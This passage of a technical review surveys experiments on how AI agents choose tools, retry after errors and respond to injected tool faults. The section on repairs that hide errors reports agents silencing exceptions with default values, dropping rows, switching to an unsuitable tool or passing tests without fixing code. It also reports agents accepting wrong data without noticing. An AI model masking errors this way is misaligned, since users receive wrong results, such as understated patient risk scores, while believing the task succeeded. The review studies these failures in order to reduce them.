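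The simulated environment may have caused this odd result. When a model calls a tool, the environment returns the stored output for that task if there is one, and the rules Babu and Iyer describe don't include checking whether the tool's inputs were available. A model that sees all 100 tools could therefore skip a step and still reach the goal, but a model shown only the tools whose inputs are available could not. This would also explain how Nova 2 Lite completed every task with the full list even though it made an average of 1.1 wrong choices per task.

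The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of their similarity, because each filter changes both and sometimes also removes the right tool. A filter that reliably keeps the right tool helps a weak model far more than a strong one. Given all 100 tools, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of them. Given one tool at a time, Haiku completed 94%.

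### What vendors report about tool search

Anthropic reports that its tool search raised accuracy on internal MCP tests from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5, compared with loading every tool definition at the start. OpenAI released its own tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*, tool search cut total token use by 47% with no change in accuracy in OpenAI's test on 250 tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark.

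Two companies with competing products got much worse results for Anthropic's search. Arcade.dev, which sells tools for agents, tested it with 25 everyday requests on 4,027 tools. In December 2025, Stacklok compared it with its own search, MCP Optimizer, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. MCP Optimizer found the right tool for 98% of requests, and the model chose that tool for 94%.

| Test of tool search | Library | Requests | Measure | Result |
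|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | size not given | internal tests | accuracy | 74% (Opus 4), 88.1% (Opus 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 36 MCP servers | 250 tasks | accuracy and tokens | same accuracy, 47% fewer tokens |
| Stacklok | 2,792 tools | one invented request per tool | right tool found; right tool chosen | 48%; 34% |
| Arcade.dev | 4,027 tools | 25 | right tool found | 56% (patterns), 64% (BM25) |
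| Ng | 10,000 tools | 1,100 | right tool found by a rebuilt BM25 search | 57% |

Anthropic and OpenAI compared search with loading every definition, while the competitors measured how often search finds the right tool in a library of thousands. Search can miss often and still do better than loading every definition, so the two sets of results are consistent.

The libraries must also have differed in difficulty. In Stacklok's test, the search missed the right tool half the time, and Opus 4.5 could hardly have scored 88.1% in Anthropic's test with a search that poor. Anthropic's library was probably smaller or its requests easier, but as Stacklok points out, the company hasn't published the data. OpenAI's library was probably not huge either, since Mazhar and colleagues count 232 read-only tools in their version of MCP-Atlas, which has the same number of servers.

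The competitors' tests also have weaknesses. Arcade.dev's test used only 25 requests, so its 64% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Its strict marking also counted a miss when the search tool returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`. But the search tool also failed to find `Gmail_SendEmail` for a request to send an email, which strict marking doesn't explain. Stacklok's test gives every tool one request, so an obscure tool counts as much as one that people use every day.

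Stacklok blames the low score of Anthropic's tool search mainly on the search itself, but its own figures suggest that the model also chose less accurately from the results. When Anthropic's search had found the right tool, Sonnet 4.5 chose it in about 71% of cases (34 out of 48), compared with 96% for Stacklok's search. Perhaps the other tools in Anthropic's results were more confusing. In a separate test, Stacklok compared its search with showing the model every tool. With the search, accuracy rose from 38% to 69.4% for the small model gpt-oss-20B and from 83.2% to 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4, from 94.6% to 93.4%. This fits the pattern in Babu and Iyer's results.

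Mazhar and colleagues report figures for late-2026 models, but not for either company's search. They combined the tools from PlanBench-XL and MCP-Atlas into a library of 1,897 tools and searched it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The PlanBench-XL score is the share of tasks in which the model gave the right answer and called every tool on a valid route. The MCP-Atlas score is based on how many of the expected facts appear in the answer.

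| Tools the model received | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench-XL: top 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PlanBench-XL: top 500 | 18.7% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| PlanBench-XL: repeated searches | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| MCP-Atlas: right tools only | 66.5 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| MCP-Atlas: top 50 | 48.3 | 56.6 | 64.1 |
| MCP-Atlas: top 500 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MCP-Atlas: repeated searches | 60.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 |

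On MCP-Atlas, searching again as the task progressed brought GPT-6 Luna within six points of the score it got when given the right tools, and the other two models slightly above theirs. On PlanBench-XL, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash solved every task when given the right tools but only about a third when they had to search. In one of these tasks, the agent gets a shipment number and must find out when a refund was completed. It has to get from the shipment to the order, the return request, an internal review and the refund before it can look up the time, and the later tools have little to do with the wording of the request. Modern models can therefore choose tools well and still fail because their searches don't return the ones they need.

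### How much the wording of a description matters

Rewording a tool's description can change how often a model picks it, even if the tool does the same thing. Ng cites a study in which the rate changed more than tenfold. Ng doesn't name the study or the models, so it is hard to tell how widely the figure applies.

If the effect is close to that large, developers of competing tools can get agents to call their tools more often by advertising in the descriptions. An agent choosing between two risk calculators might then prefer the one with the more confident description, and that choice would not cause an error when the code runs.

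Within a single library, rewording tool names and descriptions is one of the easiest improvements to make. Anthropic contrasts a tool called `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what the user can search by and what comes back. It also advises including the service's name in the tool's name. Li recommends descriptions that state what is unique about each skill, such as "compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data". Neither tests the advice directly. Sorathiya and colleagues measured a large gain from better descriptions when the originals were poor, but they changed the text used for both search and ranking, so the gain isn't purely an effect on the model's choice.

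### Does the model overlook the right tool?

A model might choose wrongly from a long list because it pays too little attention to the right tool. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested this in June 2026 by measuring attention inside small open models. As a language model produces each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token influences the next step. Chen added up the weights on each tool's definition and averaged them over the model's layers. The attention margin compares the right tool with the others:

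```
margin = attention to the right tool's definition
         - average attention to the distractors' definitions
```

If the right tool gets 4% of the attention and three distractors get 1%, 2% and 3%, the margin is two percentage points.

Chen ran 300 requests from BFCL, a standard tool-calling benchmark, on each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 attempts. In 80% of those failures, the right tool got more attention than any other, compared with 21% if attention were random. The right tool got the least attention in only 10%. Chen concludes that the models usually attend to the right tool and go wrong later, when they turn what they have processed into a choice.

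To test this, Chen tried to repair the failures, both by editing the prompt and by changing numbers inside the model.

| Change | Failures fixed | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Put the right tool first in the prompt | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Repeat the right tool in the prompt | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Raise the score of the right tool's name at the output | 59.1% | 0% |
| Increase attention to the right tool | 90.9% | 2.7% |
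| Shift the model's internal state towards the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |

These are averages over the three models. Chen reports that prompt edits fixed at most 23%, compared with 59% to 91% for the changes inside the model.

The comparison is limited evidence of where the fault lies, because the repairs differ in strength. All of them require knowing the correct tool in advance, and the internal repairs steer the model towards it by an adjustable amount. Strong enough steering can make a model choose almost any tool, and Chen found that increasing attention to a distractor made the models choose the correct tool far less often. Moving a tool to the top of the list affects the model's choice much less, so it would fix fewer failures wherever the fault was.

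Chen also argues that the two best repairs fixed largely the same failures, with an overlap of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is only slightly above the overlap of about 0.83 expected by chance from two independent repairs that each fix 91% of failures. The conclusion doesn't rest on this overlap alone, because, according to Chen, earlier research on models' internal states placed the fault at the same late stage.

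The scoring method matters even more. Chen determined the models' choices by calculating the probability of each tool's name, and those choices were right 78.0% of the time. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time, which means about 64 failures in 900 attempts instead of 198. At least two-thirds of the 198 failures therefore came from the scoring method and wouldn't occur in normal use. The 80% figure may not hold for the remaining failures.

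Chen also built a repair that doesn't need the right answer. If the model is unsure, a program picks whichever of the top three candidates gets the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%, still below the 92.9% from free writing. The repair only corrects the tool's name. When Chen scored complete calls, including the inputs, the system did 19 points worse than free writing, while giving the model the program's pick as a hint did 1.8 points better, a difference within the noise. In a scripted airline task with several steps, the repair lowered accuracy by 27 points.

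The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. Chen repeated the attention-boosting experiment on ten open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and it worked on all of them. Whether frontier models fail in the same way is unknown.

Chen's result is compatible with the evidence that shorter lists help. Even if the model already attends to the right tool, each distractor is another answer it might give. Accuracy also fell with length in Chen's own data, from 55% to 37% for Qwen2.5-3B on longer lists of up to 20 tools. This explanation also fits Li's competitor test, where similar skills caused errors on a list of only 20.

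It would also explain why moving the right tool to the top helps so little. A developer who suspects the model is confusing two tools will probably gain more by removing one or merging the two than by reordering them.

### Trying the candidates before choosing

Descriptions sometimes can't settle the choice. A request for sales leads might fit a database, a notes app or a spreadsheet service, and the agent can only find out which one holds the data by looking. Mazhar and colleagues designed a method for this, called BRIA, which works as follows:

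1. The agent searches for tools and works normally until at least two candidates could meet the same need.
2. A control program creates a separate branch for each candidate. Every branch starts with the same task and the same earlier results, and none can see what happens in the others.
3. The model investigates each candidate in its branch, running tools and searching for more if necessary. It must finish with a conclusion that cites at least one successful tool result, or the branch counts as unresolved.
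4. The agent compares the branches and adopts one, several or none. It carries on with the adopted results, and the rest don't enter its context window.

In one task, a user asked for the title, price and purchase method of a video game bought on a certain date, but didn't say where the records were. One branch searched a film database and found nothing. The other searched a shop database and found the sale in a collection called Customers. MCP-Zero, the repeated-search method in the earlier table, found a record in the shop's purchase history that gave only the category "Accessories". It stopped searching after that.

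The table shows BRIA's scores on the library of 1,897 tools, with 75 tasks per benchmark. The token figures are the average number of tokens the models read per task.

| Benchmark and model | BRIA's score | Gain over repeated searches | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench-XL, GPT-6 Luna | 22.7% | 4.0 | 660,000 |
| PlanBench-XL, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.3% | 0 | 1,020,000 |
| PlanBench-XL, GLM-5.3 Flash | 38.7% | 6.7 | 890,000 |
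| MCP-Atlas, GPT-6 Luna | 62.4 | 1.9 | 440,000 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.8 | 14.4 | 610,000 |
| MCP-Atlas, GLM-5.3 Flash | 81.5 | 2.9 | 410,000 |

Only the 14-point gain is large. The gains on PlanBench-XL were three, zero and five tasks out of 75. BRIA still uses many tokens, up to a million per task, but on PlanBench-XL it used less than half as many input tokens as repeated searches.

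Much of the benefit seems to come from better searching. In a run of GPT-6 Luna on all 327 PlanBench-XL tasks, BRIA created branches in only 24.5% of them. BRIA's search queries describe each missing capability precisely, for example, as a tool that turns a return audit number into a refund number, and repeating a query brings up tools the agent hasn't seen yet. Even so, the agent found a complete set of tools for only 83 of the 327 tasks, compared with 68 for MCP-Zero. When it had a complete set, it succeeded 81.9% of the time.

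The test with blockers gives the clearest evidence that the branches themselves help, because the agent had all the right tools and didn't need to search. BRIA raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 48% to 88%, Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 96% to 98.7% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 92% to 97.3%. GPT-6 Luna scored higher than it had with only the right tools, because it was less likely to give up early, so some of the gain comes from persistence rather than better choices.

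Branches may use only tools that read data, because discarding a branch's results wouldn't undo an email it had sent or an order it had placed. Mazhar and colleagues suggest using a sealed-off copy of the system for tools that take such actions, or reversing the actions afterwards, but they haven't tested either.

BRIA can also miss silent failures. The control program checks that the cited result came from the branch, but not whether it supports the conclusion. If a candidate returns nothing or an error, the agent can easily reject it. In the pneumonia example, however, separate branches for CURB-65 and CRB65 would both run without an exception and return a score of 1, so comparing the results wouldn't help the agent choose.

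## Experiments on retrying after an error message

An exception shows where the code stopped and roughly why. In the CURB-65 example, the message identified `urea_level` as an unexpected argument, which was enough to fix that fault. But an exception doesn't show whether the model chose the right tool, whether it passed the right values, or whether the result would have been correct. If the code runs, there is no error message, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that agents often accept faulty data without retrying.

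Most experiments on repair give the model more help than a tool-calling agent usually gets, because they use programming benchmarks in which each problem comes with unit tests. If the code runs but returns a wrong result, a test fails, and the model is told, for example, that the code returned 0 instead of 10. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) points out that this is much less informative than a crash, which narrows the search for the bug to one line or path. But the failed test still reveals an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. An agent calling tools for a new request usually has no tests, because nobody knows the answer yet, so the gains in these benchmarks may not carry over to such agents.

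### Up to five attempts, with tests

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on short Python problems, with up to five attempts at each. After each failure, the model received its last program and the error message. The table shows the share of problems solved on two benchmarks, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (257 problems).

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After one repair | After two | After four | MBPP, first attempt | After four |
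|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
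| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

Every model improved, and the first two repairs accounted for at least three quarters of the gain. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the problems are easy, so this pattern is more useful than the scores.

The models fixed some types of error more often than others. On HumanEval they fixed about 77% of name errors, such as a misspelled variable, and 66% of syntax errors. They fixed only about 45% of assertion errors, which occur when the code runs but fails a test.

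Assertion errors were also the most common type of first failure for all seven models. An agent without tests would have received a normal-looking result from that code and stopped. Much of the gain in the table therefore comes from repairs that such an agent would never attempt. Arimbur also used the same tests for feedback and the final score, so a program merely fitted to the tests would count as solved.

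The tests an agent writes for itself seem to be a poor guide to whether its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build up a feature in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Some of the agents ran Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem is not limited to old models. If a model misunderstands the request, it will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong tests can even steer a model away from a correct program.

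### Repair or a fresh attempt?

A retry after an error message can succeed because of the message or because the model gets another attempt. Testing whether the message helps therefore requires comparing repair with the same number of fresh attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With equal budgets, repair did not always beat fresh attempts, especially when the budget was small, and it was hard to predict when it would. Repair worked better when the model started from a varied set of first programs.

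Arimbur repeated the comparison on HumanEval with four newer models. Five fresh attempts scored higher than repair with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), repair scored two to four points higher with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, and the two methods tied with Qwen3 32B. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but the comparison is misleading because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas fresh sampling drew five programs for every problem. With Qwen3 32B, repair used roughly 450 tokens per attempt and fresh sampling 270, so fresh sampling might have used fewer tokens overall if it had also stopped at the first pass. The two methods also differed in how much randomness the model used.

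*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether any benefit from feedback comes from a failed test refuting the program or simply from the model seeing its attempt again. The experiment used 290 pairs of a task and a small model (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new attempts. A task counted as solved only if one program passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

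| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Its failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |
| Facts from the failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice in the same layout | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The model did worse when it saw its failed program again. It solved 25 tasks with a fresh attempt that it missed when shown only the program, and missed 7 that it solved with the program. When the model saw its program, adding real test facts helped more than adding generic advice. It solved 22 tasks with the facts that it missed with the advice, and 7 with the advice that it missed with the facts. But the facts only brought it back to the level of a fresh attempt, which needed a prompt less than a third as long.

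The prompts that included the failed program were longer, so their length may explain some of the harm. In a separate sample of 60 tasks, the comparison between real facts and generic advice had the opposite result. The models are also tiny, and Arimbur's results hint that stronger models use error messages better.

The visible tests missed many errors. Fresh attempts passed them on 42 tasks, but on 16 of those tasks no program passed both the visible and the hidden tests. A loop that stopped at the first program to pass the visible tests would have returned a wrong program on all 16.

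### Guidance that does not depend on the error

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) studies agents that control a simulated robot arm by writing Python. When a program fails, a rule-based script assigns the failure one of 14 labels and looks up a fixed template for it. For example, if the arm grasped a cube but didn't lift it, the model receives a template with the instruction to call `lift` after the grasp. The simulator resets the scene, and the model writes a new program without seeing the old one. The table covers 252 failures of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at lifting and stacking cubes, with up to five retries per failure.

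| Retry prompt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Template for the failure that occurred | 85.3% |
| Templates for different failures on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed template per task | 86.1% |
| No guidance | 68.3% |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
| Template for the failure, plus the old program to edit | 21.4% |

The templates helped a lot, but matching them to the failure made no detectable difference. They seem to have worked as general advice about the task, which a developer can give before anything goes wrong. On 700 new scenes, including the fixed template in the initial prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, success reached 92.4% with this prompt and 89.6% with templates matched to each failure, a difference that could be due to chance.

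Editing the old program worked very badly. Aphale and Singh also changed the instructions in that condition, so the old program may not be the only cause, but the result is consistent with İşcan's.

General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. The advice in one template was to grasp objects at the centre, but fitting a nut required gripping the rim. On that task, recovery was 82.5% with the templates and 97.5% without guidance. The templates may also help stronger models less, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered from the same 52 of 55 stacking failures with or without them. An agent calling real tools faces a harder problem than these robots because no simulator checks its result or undoes its last attempt.

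### Retrying a data query without tests

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) describes the experiment that most closely resembles an agent working on a new request. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python to answer 30 questions using the live data service of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. One question was about the gap between women's and men's unemployment. After a failure, the model could be told that its code had crashed, broken a safety rule or printed output in the wrong format, but it was never told whether its number was right. Each condition had 90 runs.

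| What the model received | Attempts | Code ran | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 1 | 71 | 25 | 46 |
| The question and a description of the dataset | 1 | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| The same, with error messages after failures | up to 3 | 90 | 69 | 21 |
| The same, with the request simply sent again | up to 3 | 87 | 69 | 18 |

Retrying with the error message and resending the request without it gave the same number of correct answers. With 30 questions, a true difference of about 12 points in either direction is still possible. Resending probably worked so well because many failures were trivial. In the single-attempt runs with a dataset description, 15 of the 21 failures came from importing Python's `sys` module, which Necula's safety checker blocked. A second attempt will often avoid such an error.

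The benefit of retrying was also smaller than it appears in the table. In the runs with error messages, 55 answers were already correct on the first attempt, compared with 46 in the single-attempt runs that used the same prompt. Retrying then turned 14 of the 20 loud failures into correct answers and the other 6 into silent failures.

Before the retries, 15 of the 70 delivered answers (21%) were wrong. Afterwards, 21 of 90 (23%) were wrong. This is close to what the retry calculation predicts if repairs have the same odds as first attempts. Six of the 20 repaired answers (30%) were wrong, but that sample is too small to show that repairs are worse.

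The dataset description had a larger effect on errors that raise no exception, cutting the number of answers that used the wrong filters from 39 to 4. As in the robot experiment, much of the improvement came from information the model could have had before its first attempt.

### Revisions that break correct programs

An agent that keeps checking and revising its work can break a correct program, whereas a loop that retries only after an exception can't, because it doesn't change code that runs without error. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 faulty functions three times each, even if an earlier revision had already fixed them. When the model was given up-to-date test results, 123 of 150 programs were correct after the first revision, but only 101 were correct after the second. The counts imply that the second revision fixed 4 of the 27 wrong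 programs and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones.

Let `q` be the chance that the current program is correct, `a` the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program and `b` the chance that it breaks a correct one. Another revision then changes the chance of a correct program by

```
(1 - q) × a - q × b
```

which is positive only if `q` is below `a/(a + b)`. For the second revision, `a` was 4/27 and `b` was 26/123, so the break-even point was about 41%. With 82% of the programs already correct, the agent should have stopped.

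These rates come from programs the model wrote during the runs, so those still wrong after a revision were probably the hardest to fix. Gao and colleagues therefore also started every condition from the same stored programs, one wrong and one correct for each of 27 tasks, with five runs each. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| What the model saw | Wrong programs fixed, out of 135 | Correct programs broken, out of 135 | Break-even `q` |
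|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed test report on the current program | 120 | 4 | 97% |
| Only whether the current program passed | 115 | 4 | 97% |
| No test information | 126 | 10 | 93% |
| Neutral text as long as a report | 119 | 17 | 88% |
| Detailed report on an earlier, wrong version | – | 34 | – |

The outdated report did by far the most damage. In one task, the program had to encrypt text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The wrong version shifted by 12 and the corrected one by 4. When Qwen2.5-7B received the report on the wrong version, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The expected outputs in the report were correct, but the failures it listed had already been fixed.

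To prevent this, Gao and colleagues propose attaching a fingerprint of the program and the tests to every piece of evidence. If the fingerprint doesn't match the current program, the agent has to run the tests again before it revises anything. Applied to the recorded runs, this rule would have blocked all 34 harmful revisions. In a live test with the 7B model, the researchers combined it with a rule that accepts a revision only if it passes extra tests. All 135 correct programs stayed correct, compared with 122 without the rules, but the agent fixed only 93 wrong programs instead of 100. Both differences could be due to chance.

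### Repairs that hide the error

In a retry loop, any change that stops the exception ends the loop. Some of these changes leave the fault in place and remove only the message. Suppose a patient's record gives the urea as `"9.1 H"`, where the laboratory has added an H to mark a high value. Python can't convert that text to a number, so the code stops. The model might repair it like this:

```python
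try:
    urea = float(record["urea"])
except ValueError:
    urea = 0
```

The code now runs, but the patient loses a point on CURB-65. Only abnormal readings carry a letter, so the default value replaces exactly the readings that matter to the score. If the agent were averaging the urea of 500 patients and dropped every row that failed to convert, it would remove the sickest patients and report too low an average.

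Code can also drop rows without raising an exception. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes an agent that lost a whole year of data when it combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows that match in both.

Switching tools can hide an error too. If the record contains no urea value, a call to CURB-65 fails because a required input is missing. An agent that switches to CRB65, which doesn't use urea, gets a score, but CRB65 is the wrong tool for a hospital patient.

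In *SilentProbe* (2026), a test of public web services as agent tools, a model searched for "engineering", got no rows and tried the same word again. It then dropped the filter and received all 42,619,384 rows in the database. The agent got an empty result in 94 runs. In 11 of those, it tried another value before answering, but it never recovered the data.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents catch an exception, insert a default, drop rows or switch tools to make an error go away. The nearest measurement is in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 265 crashes from 18 open-source projects. Each program was paused where it crashed, and an agent wrote code that changed the program's variables so that it could continue. The best combination of agent and model, Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, got 101 programs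 to complete the call under test, of which 76 passed the test and 25 produced a wrong result.

Across the 12 combinations of agent and model, 12% to 56% of the programs that completed the call failed the test. An ordinary retry loop may do better because it can rewrite the faulty code and start again, while these agents could only patch a running program.

A repair that passed the test could still have side effects. For example, the image library Pillow stops with an error when a file is incomplete. An agent can get past this by turning on an option to load truncated images, but that option also makes Pillow skip some later checks on other files.

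### When to retry and when to stop

The right response depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, from errors that name a bad value. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error and correct the value if the error names a bad one. If the service refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

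Models don't reliably make these distinctions. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Woo and colleagues built a program that recognises the type of error and appends a message to the conversation with one sentence on what to do. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which mix visible failures with silently altered data.

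Llama models had severe trouble stopping when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation. This seems to contradict the experiments in which models did better without their old program. A possible explanation is that models tend to copy a wrong program when they can see it, while a refused call gives them evidence that trying again is pointless.

Repeating a call is safe only if the tool has no side effects or can recognise a duplicate. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore tests a narrow rule for connection errors. The rule allows at most three attempts, with waits of one and two seconds between them, and only for a short list of approved queries. After that, the agent decides what to do. In one condition with a temporary fault, the agent recovered in all 102 runs without the rule, so automatic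 retries could not improve its recovery rate.

For other errors, a low limit on retries seems sensible. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents usually keep working long after they have lost any chance of success, and it recommends limiting the number of repair attempts. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), raising the limits on steps and running time only prolonged unproductive loops.

In *LACUNA* (2026), programs call agents as functions. An agent that runs out of retries raises an exception with the last error messages, so the failure is visible to the program that called it. That program can still catch the exception and use a fallback value, which would hide the error.

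Besides a limit on retries, an agent needs a rule for accepting a result. Gao and colleagues compared several such rules on their 900 recorded runs. When the model alone decided whether it was finished, it accepted a program in 99.8% of runs, and 29.5% of those programs were wrong. Also requiring the program to pass the visible tests reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong to 2.4%, and raised the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program from 70.3% to 77.8%. An agent without tests has to rely on the model's own judgment unless the developer supplies another check, such as a range of plausible values or a second calculation.

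### Returning to the tool search

Rewriting the code can't help if the search missed the right tool, but none of these experiments measures what happens when an exception sends the agent back to the search step. The closest is the prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026), which includes a note that different combinations of tools may do the job and an instruction to stop and report the failed step if no available tool can do it. Mazhar and colleagues' agents searched repeatedly as the task progressed, but not in response to exceptions.

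A misspelled input name is little evidence that the model chose the wrong tool. An exception is a better reason to search again when the request can't supply a required input, because the model may have picked a tool for a different kind of problem. The new search should describe the task. If the agent searches for any tool that accepts the available inputs, it will find CRB65 for the hospital patient without a urea value, when it should ask for the blood test.

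## Experiments in which tools fail or return wrong data

An agent retries or searches again only if something looks wrong. Researchers use fault injection to find out what it does when a wrong result looks right. They deliberately make a tool fail or return wrong data, then observe how the agent responds.

A silent failure looks the same as a success in an ordinary log, so researchers can't count the failures the agent missed. In a fault-injection experiment, the researcher decides which call returns wrong data and what that data is, and knows what the tool would otherwise have returned. The same task without the fault serves as a control.

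Engineers have long tested computer systems by making parts of them fail or return wrong data. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind with language models, gave them a broken calculator. According to Kraishan, the models often accepted its wrong results, though a short warning in the prompt helped.

### How often agents notice

In October 2026, Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated apps for files, share trading, travel and other uses. Some runs contained a single fault, after which the tools worked normally. A separate model, which wasn't told which runs contained a fault, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

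| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| An error message | 91.3% |

If the 26.8% rate of unfounded complaints in the first row also applies to wrong values, agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values in the second row.

The models date from 2024 and 2025 and form three pairs, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary version. The reasoning versions noticed fewer problems (by 9 points) and changed their next action more often (by 10 points), but they did not recover more often. Asking the agent to check every result made no difference, though Kraishan tested this on only one pair, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

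Wrong values seemed to have little effect on the final state of the apps. When a tool returned a wrong value, the apps ended in the same state as in a clean run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two clean runs of the same task. This comparison doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so it can't detect when an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it without changing anything in the apps.

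*When Tools Fail* measures completed tasks instead. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each run without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either visible, such as a "404" error, or silent, such as a negative stock count, and it affects either the first call to a tool or every call. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent picks, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

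| Model and prompt | No fault | Visible, first call | Visible, every call | Silent, first call | Silent, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Without the warning, models completed only about 6% of the tasks in which a silent fault affected just the first call, even though calling the tool again would have fixed the problem. The warning says that tools may fail and lists ways to recover, which may be why it helped more than Kraishan's one-line request. Even with the warning, the nine models tested had an average recovery rate 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for visible ones.

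Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 points on fault-free tasks but only 5 points on recovery.

### When the agent passes a wrong input

The unit error in the CURB-65 example starts with the agent's own input, so corrupting a tool's output doesn't reproduce it. AgentProp-Bench, a benchmark from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), reproduces it more closely by changing an input. A program intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one input with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. The agent then continues with the result for the wrong value.

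Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same model and task, but only one included the wrong input. The wrong input raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. The seven models tested, which include GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, are old.

In many of these runs the altered call never ran properly, so the wrong value could not spread. In the 376 pairs where the agent's calls ran without errors, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks in this group that the agents answered correctly without the change, they got 186 (67%) wrong with the change. Gurram selected the group by what happened in the altered runs, so the comparison is not strictly causal, but it is still a useful estimate of how often a wrong input reaches the final answer if the call runs.

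Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 points in the altered runs, but the model executed no tool in 165 of those 175 runs. It was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the alterations. A model can therefore appear robust in a fault-injection test because it doesn't use its tools.

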